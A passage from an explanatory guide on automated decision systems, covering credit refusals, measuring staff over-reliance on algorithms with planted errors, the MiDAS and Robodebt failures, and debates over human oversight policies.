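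The paper is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed. It does not show that any real lender has overcharged anyone, and real lenders' mistakes surely overlap less neatly than those in the model. In the basic version of the model, every borrower eventually gets credit, but in reality every bank turns some people away. Better technology can also help borrowers in the model. If new lenders find a cheap way to assess the borrowers who are hardest to judge, those borrowers pay less, and so do some who stay with the most expensive lenders.

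The model can help an applicant choose a second lender. A freelancer with an irregular income should look for one that examines bank statements or has staff who read applications, because another lender that relies on the same bureau score will probably refuse him too. Before applying, he can ask which bureau the lender uses and whether it considers other evidence.

Each application can also lower the applicant's credit score. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, studied a scoring rule that counts several credit enquiries within 14 days as one. They found that an additional counted enquiry lowered people's scores by five points on average. The drop raised the two-year default rate by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier negative entries, but had no effect on later defaults among people with clean records. An applicant with past problems should therefore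 check whether the 14-day rule applies to the loan he wants, make his applications within that period if it does, and avoid lenders that are likely to refuse him.

*Searching for Approval*, by Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues, found that mortgage borrowers who searched a lot ended up with more expensive loans than those who searched less. Searching probably didn't cause the higher rates. Riskier applicants get more refusals, so they have to keep looking and then accept what they can get.

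### When to accept the refusal

An applicant who has found no false data and has nothing to add should consider whether he would be better off without the loan. In the earlier example, the loan was worth 6 per 100 to him if he repaid and cost him 20 per 100 if he defaulted, so he gains on average only if his chance of default is below 6 / (6 + 20), or 23%. The lender's threshold was 9.1%, so he has reason to try another lender if his real risk is between 9.1% and 23%. If his risk is higher than that, both he and the lender are better off without the loan.

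The limit is lower at a more expensive lender. If extra interest reduces the loan's value to him from 6 to 3, he should borrow only when his risk is below 3 / (3 + 20), or about 13%. He can adjust the risk for facts the lender's software doesn't take into account, such as a new job or a baby due in the spring, but he should include facts that raise the risk as well as those that lower it.

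## Checking whether an organisation relies on its system as it should

Unlike an applicant, who sees only his own refusal, a manager, auditor or regulator can examine thousands of decisions together. They usually have the override rate to hand, and anyone with access to the system's logs can calculate it, but it is very weak evidence of whether staff use the system well.

### Why the override rate proves little

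Override logs alone don't show what share of the system's mistakes staff catch. If staff override 1% of outputs, the system may be wrong 1% of the time and staff catch every mistake, or it may be wrong 20% of the time and staff catch only one mistake in 20.

A high override rate is no better evidence that staff rely on the system as they should. Green (2021) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that European and British guidance treats decisions as solely automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. A manager worried about this could ask for more overrides, and staff could comply by overriding decisions at random.

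Suppose two teams use a system that is right 90% of the time, and each team accepts 95% of its outputs. Team A rejects half of the wrong outputs and none of the right ones, while Team B rejects 5% of each.

| Per 100 outputs | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 95 | 95 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 5 of 10 | 9.5 of 10 |
| Right outputs rejected | 0 of 90 | 4.5 of 90 |
| Overrides that were right | 5 of 5 | 0.5 of 5 |
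| Right decisions (yes-or-no cases) | 95 | 86 |

Over 10,000 cases, Team A accepts 500 wrong outputs and Team B accepts 950. Team B also wrongly overrides 450 correct outputs, so it would make fewer errors if it accepted everything.

Comparing the acceptance rate with the system's accuracy doesn't help either. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, note that researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate, and list three ways to define excessive reliance. The simplest is accepting more outputs than the system gets right. Both teams do this, even though Team A is doing very well. Another is accepting wrong outputs more often than right ones. Neither team does this, so the definition misses that Team B can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. The last definition also depends on what people would have decided without the system, which organisations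 rarely record.

### Measures that distinguish the two teams

The most useful figures are the shares of right and wrong outputs that staff accept. Team A accepts 100% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones, while Team B accepts 95% of both. A wider gap between the two shares means staff are better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

To check whether it relies on its system as it should, an organisation has to find out which outputs were wrong. It can draw a random sample of files and have an experienced employee decide each one again without seeing the output or the first decision. The sample must include files on which staff agreed with the system, because those contain the wrong outputs that staff accepted. This works well for benefit claims, where an investigator can establish whether someone was working in a given week. A lender can't learn whether a refused applicant would have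 repaid, but it can check whether the debts in the applicant's file were real.

Raees and Papangelis found that eight of the 22 studies in their review reported how often people agreed with the system, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether people were right to agree or switch. Raees and Papangelis recommend using the four cases of disagreement described at the start to measure how often people rightly switch to the system's answer and how often they rightly keep their own. These measures require people's first answers, which an organisation can get by hiding the system's output on a sample of files until staff have recorded a provisional decision.

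An auditor who compares such figures with published ones should check what the researchers divided by. The officer described earlier disagrees with a 90% accurate system on 26 files in 100. She is right and the system is wrong on eight of those, and both are wrong on two files where they agree. If she gives way on four of the eight, she has accepted six of the system's ten wrong outputs (60%) and four of the eight she had spotted (50%). The over-reliance formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the four by all 26 disagreements, which gives 15%.

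Published figures are also poor benchmarks for professionals. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and few followed people long enough to see how their reliance changed. An organisation will learn more by comparing its teams with each other and with their own results from the previous year.

Outcomes of overridden cases are easier to collect. In the loan example, approving a flagged applicant makes money only if the chance of default is below 9.1%. If 5% of the flagged applicants whom officers approved went on to default, the overrides made money, provided there were enough of them to rule out luck. But this measure leaves out every case where staff accepted the system's output. An officer who correctly overrides one flag a year has a perfect record on this measure, but may have missed hundreds of the system's mistakes.

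Time per case is mainly useful for detecting neglect. A caseworker who closes a 20-page file in 15 seconds can't have read it. A long time is weaker evidence that she did, since she may have been doing something else. Logs of which documents she opened are better evidence than time spent. If managers set a minimum time, staff will probably just leave files open.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can plant files with known errors in the queue instead of waiting for outcomes. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A lender might plant a file flagged "likely to default" because of a debt of 9,000, and include among the documents a letter confirming repayment, which a careful officer will find.

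Twenty planted errors are enough to distinguish teams as different as A and B. On average, Team A would catch ten and Team B one. The chance that Team B would catch five or more is below 1%, as is the chance that Team A would catch fewer than five. Distinguishing teams that catch 40% and 50% would take several hundred planted errors.

Staff who reject everything would catch every planted error, so the organisation must also measure how often they reject correct outputs. It should base the test files on real mistakes, such as refusals that it reversed on review, because testers who invent errors tend to invent obvious ones. It should also plant few errors. People catch more failures when a system fails more often, so a queue full of planted errors would make staff look more alert than they normally are. In the loan example, 1,000 clearances contain four or five real mistakes, so planting 20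 more would make errors about five times as common.

The organisation should tell staff that it plants errors, but not where. Secret tests would damage trust once someone noticed them. The organisation is testing the whole arrangement, including workload and screen design. If most of a team misses the same planted error, punishing individuals is unlikely to fix the problem.

### MiDAS and Robodebt

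Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen when an organisation doesn't check. In October 2013 it launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The court opinion *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, available on Justia, describes the stages of a fully automated fraud case. The system flagged a claim, sent the claimant a questionnaire, applied fixed rules to the answers, issued a notice of fraud and began collecting the money. A human could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire.

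State law defines fraud as an overpayment caused by an intentional misrepresentation or omission. According to the 2023 appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), claimants received a fraud finding if they did not return the questionnaire or if they chose certain multiple-choice answers. The rules therefore treated a failure to reply as evidence of intent. All four remaining plaintiffs had stopped receiving benefits before the agency flagged them, and people who no longer receive benefits may not be looking out for the agency's letters.

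The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In January 2017 the Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93% from a first state review, citing the congressman who had asked for it. An explainer from the university's science and technology policy programme, University of Michigan STPP (2024), gives 93% as the error rate of the whole system, but the figure covered only cases that the computer had decided alone. The final official count is in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

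| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 reversals in total, or 70% of the findings reviewed. These figures exclude 4,955 cases that the appeals process had already resolved. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant owed nothing.

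Involving staff did not prevent a very common mistake, which was to average wages over a quarter. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on those cases, attributes 72% of the reversals to this practice. Suppose a man earns 6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven. His wages average about 460 a week over the 13 weeks, so he appears to have worked while claiming. An investigator who accepts the average will confirm the flag, however long she spends on the file. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

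The Australian government made much the same mistake with its Robodebt scheme from 2015, when it began calculating welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over fortnights. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the social services department had received legal advice against this approach in 2014. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in late 2019.

In Michigan, several people had some of the relevant information, but few of them could act on it. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2021), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes their roles. The head of policy, a lawyer, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear from the record whether he gave it to the director in charge from April 2014, to her predecessor or to both. The later director received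 updates at least every two weeks and could order changes, but said she knew of no problems with the system. The manager who led the modernisation project testified that he and the head of policy had looked into an alleged tendency to treat every overpayment as fraud and found none.

The staff who dealt with accused people could do even less. The head of the collections unit could not stop collection, and her staff told callers who questioned a fraud finding to hang up and ring another number. The bankruptcy unit had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid when it prepared files for the state's lawyers.

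There were warning signs outside the agency too. Fox 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals exceeded 26,000 cases in April 2015, and that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of non-fraud cases. The agency could have found the problem with a very small audit. If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong from the start, a careful check of 20 chosen at random in the first month would almost certainly have found at least 12 mistakes.

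Holding individuals responsible proved difficult. In 2023 the appeals court granted immunity to the director and the head of policy because no earlier case had clearly established that the notices and appeal procedures these four plaintiffs received were inadequate. The court did not decide whether they were inadequate. The state separately agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### Whether human oversight makes a flawed system acceptable

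After August 2015, Michigan allowed only trained staff to make fraud findings. A settlement made the reforms binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Many laws also rely on human oversight of automated decisions. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend it for government algorithms, and argues that such policies can do harm.

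He starts from evidence that people are bad at deciding when to override an algorithm. Organisations adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. If oversight doesn't work, a law that requires it gives false comfort, because it lets an agency use a system that nobody would accept without a human reviewer, even though the reviewer does little to make it safer.

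It also shifts blame to the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the system's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators did poor work, but they had not chosen to buy the system, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Green thinks an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

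Defenders of human oversight can reply that the evidence is too mixed to support the argument against it. Suppliers in the Credit2B experiment reduced late payment when they had more freedom to depart from the software, and Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also accepts that better design could improve oversight, for instance by having staff decide before they see the output, though he leaves open how much it could help.

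A reviewer who catches only some mistakes may also be better than none. In Michigan the reversal rate was about half as high when an investigator took part. This is weak evidence, because the agency may have sent investigators different kinds of case, and the review covered only fraud findings, so it left out everyone whom an investigator had cleared. Green could fairly answer that human approval should not legitimise a process when 44% of its findings are reversed.

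Staff may be more useful for noticing patterns than for catching single errors. According to the district court, Michigan's director switched off automatic fraud findings because employees told her the system was finding fraud too often. This fits Green's proposal fairly well. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to win public approval for it. He would hold the agency's leaders responsible instead of the employee using the algorithm.

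Institutional review can fail as well. Michigan's managers looked for a tendency to treat overpayments as fraud and reported that there was none. A public report would have been easier to challenge, but an agency can write a long, confident justification for a bad system. An organisation should therefore not count human review as a safeguard until it has measured how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch.

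### Retrain, adjust, limit or withdraw

The right response depends on where the fault lies:

| What the checks show | Likely fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Staff miss planted errors that are visible in the file | Attention, workload or screen design | Retrain staff and change how they work |
| Staff override at random, like Team B | Poor judgement about when to override | Require a specific reason for each override |
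| Staff keep overriding flags just above the cut-off, and are right to | Threshold | Raise it |
| Mistakes cluster in one kind of case | Missing or misleading data | Send those cases to staff without an output |
| Outputs are often wrong and staff can't tell which | The system itself | Withdraw it |
| The rule behind the output is unlawful or can't support the conclusion | The rule | Stop using it at once |

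Retraining is the easiest response to order, but its benefits are easy to overrate. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the output. An organisation should therefore repeat the test with planted errors a few months after retraining. If Team B still catches only one error in 20, more training is unlikely to help, and the manager should reduce the number of files per person, change the display or remove the team's discretion to override the system.

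Before changing a threshold, the lender should look at the calibrated scores of everyone just above the cut-off, as well as the repayment records of applicants whom officers approved.

Green decides how far to limit a system by asking how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He would let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions that need little discretion, and keep an untrustworthy one away from decisions that need a lot. In the mixed cases, he would leave the decision to people unless careful tests show that the algorithm helps them. By this standard, MiDAS should never have decided whether someone intended to deceive the state. Once it had stopped averaging wages, the agency could still have used its record matching as a reason to ask a claimant a question.

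Someone must have the authority to suspend the system quickly, and the organisation should agree in advance which results would trigger a suspension. A benefit agency might stop acting on fraud flags if an independent reviewer would reverse more than five findings in a monthly sample of 50. Staff who speak to claimants need a way to report problems directly to the person who can suspend the system.

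After an organisation switches a system off, it still has to correct the system's earlier decisions. It has to find everyone the system affected, including those who never appealed, then stop collecting money from them and repay them. Michigan finished reviewing its fraud findings in August 2017, two years after it stopped making them automatically, and was still refunding more than $20.8 million.
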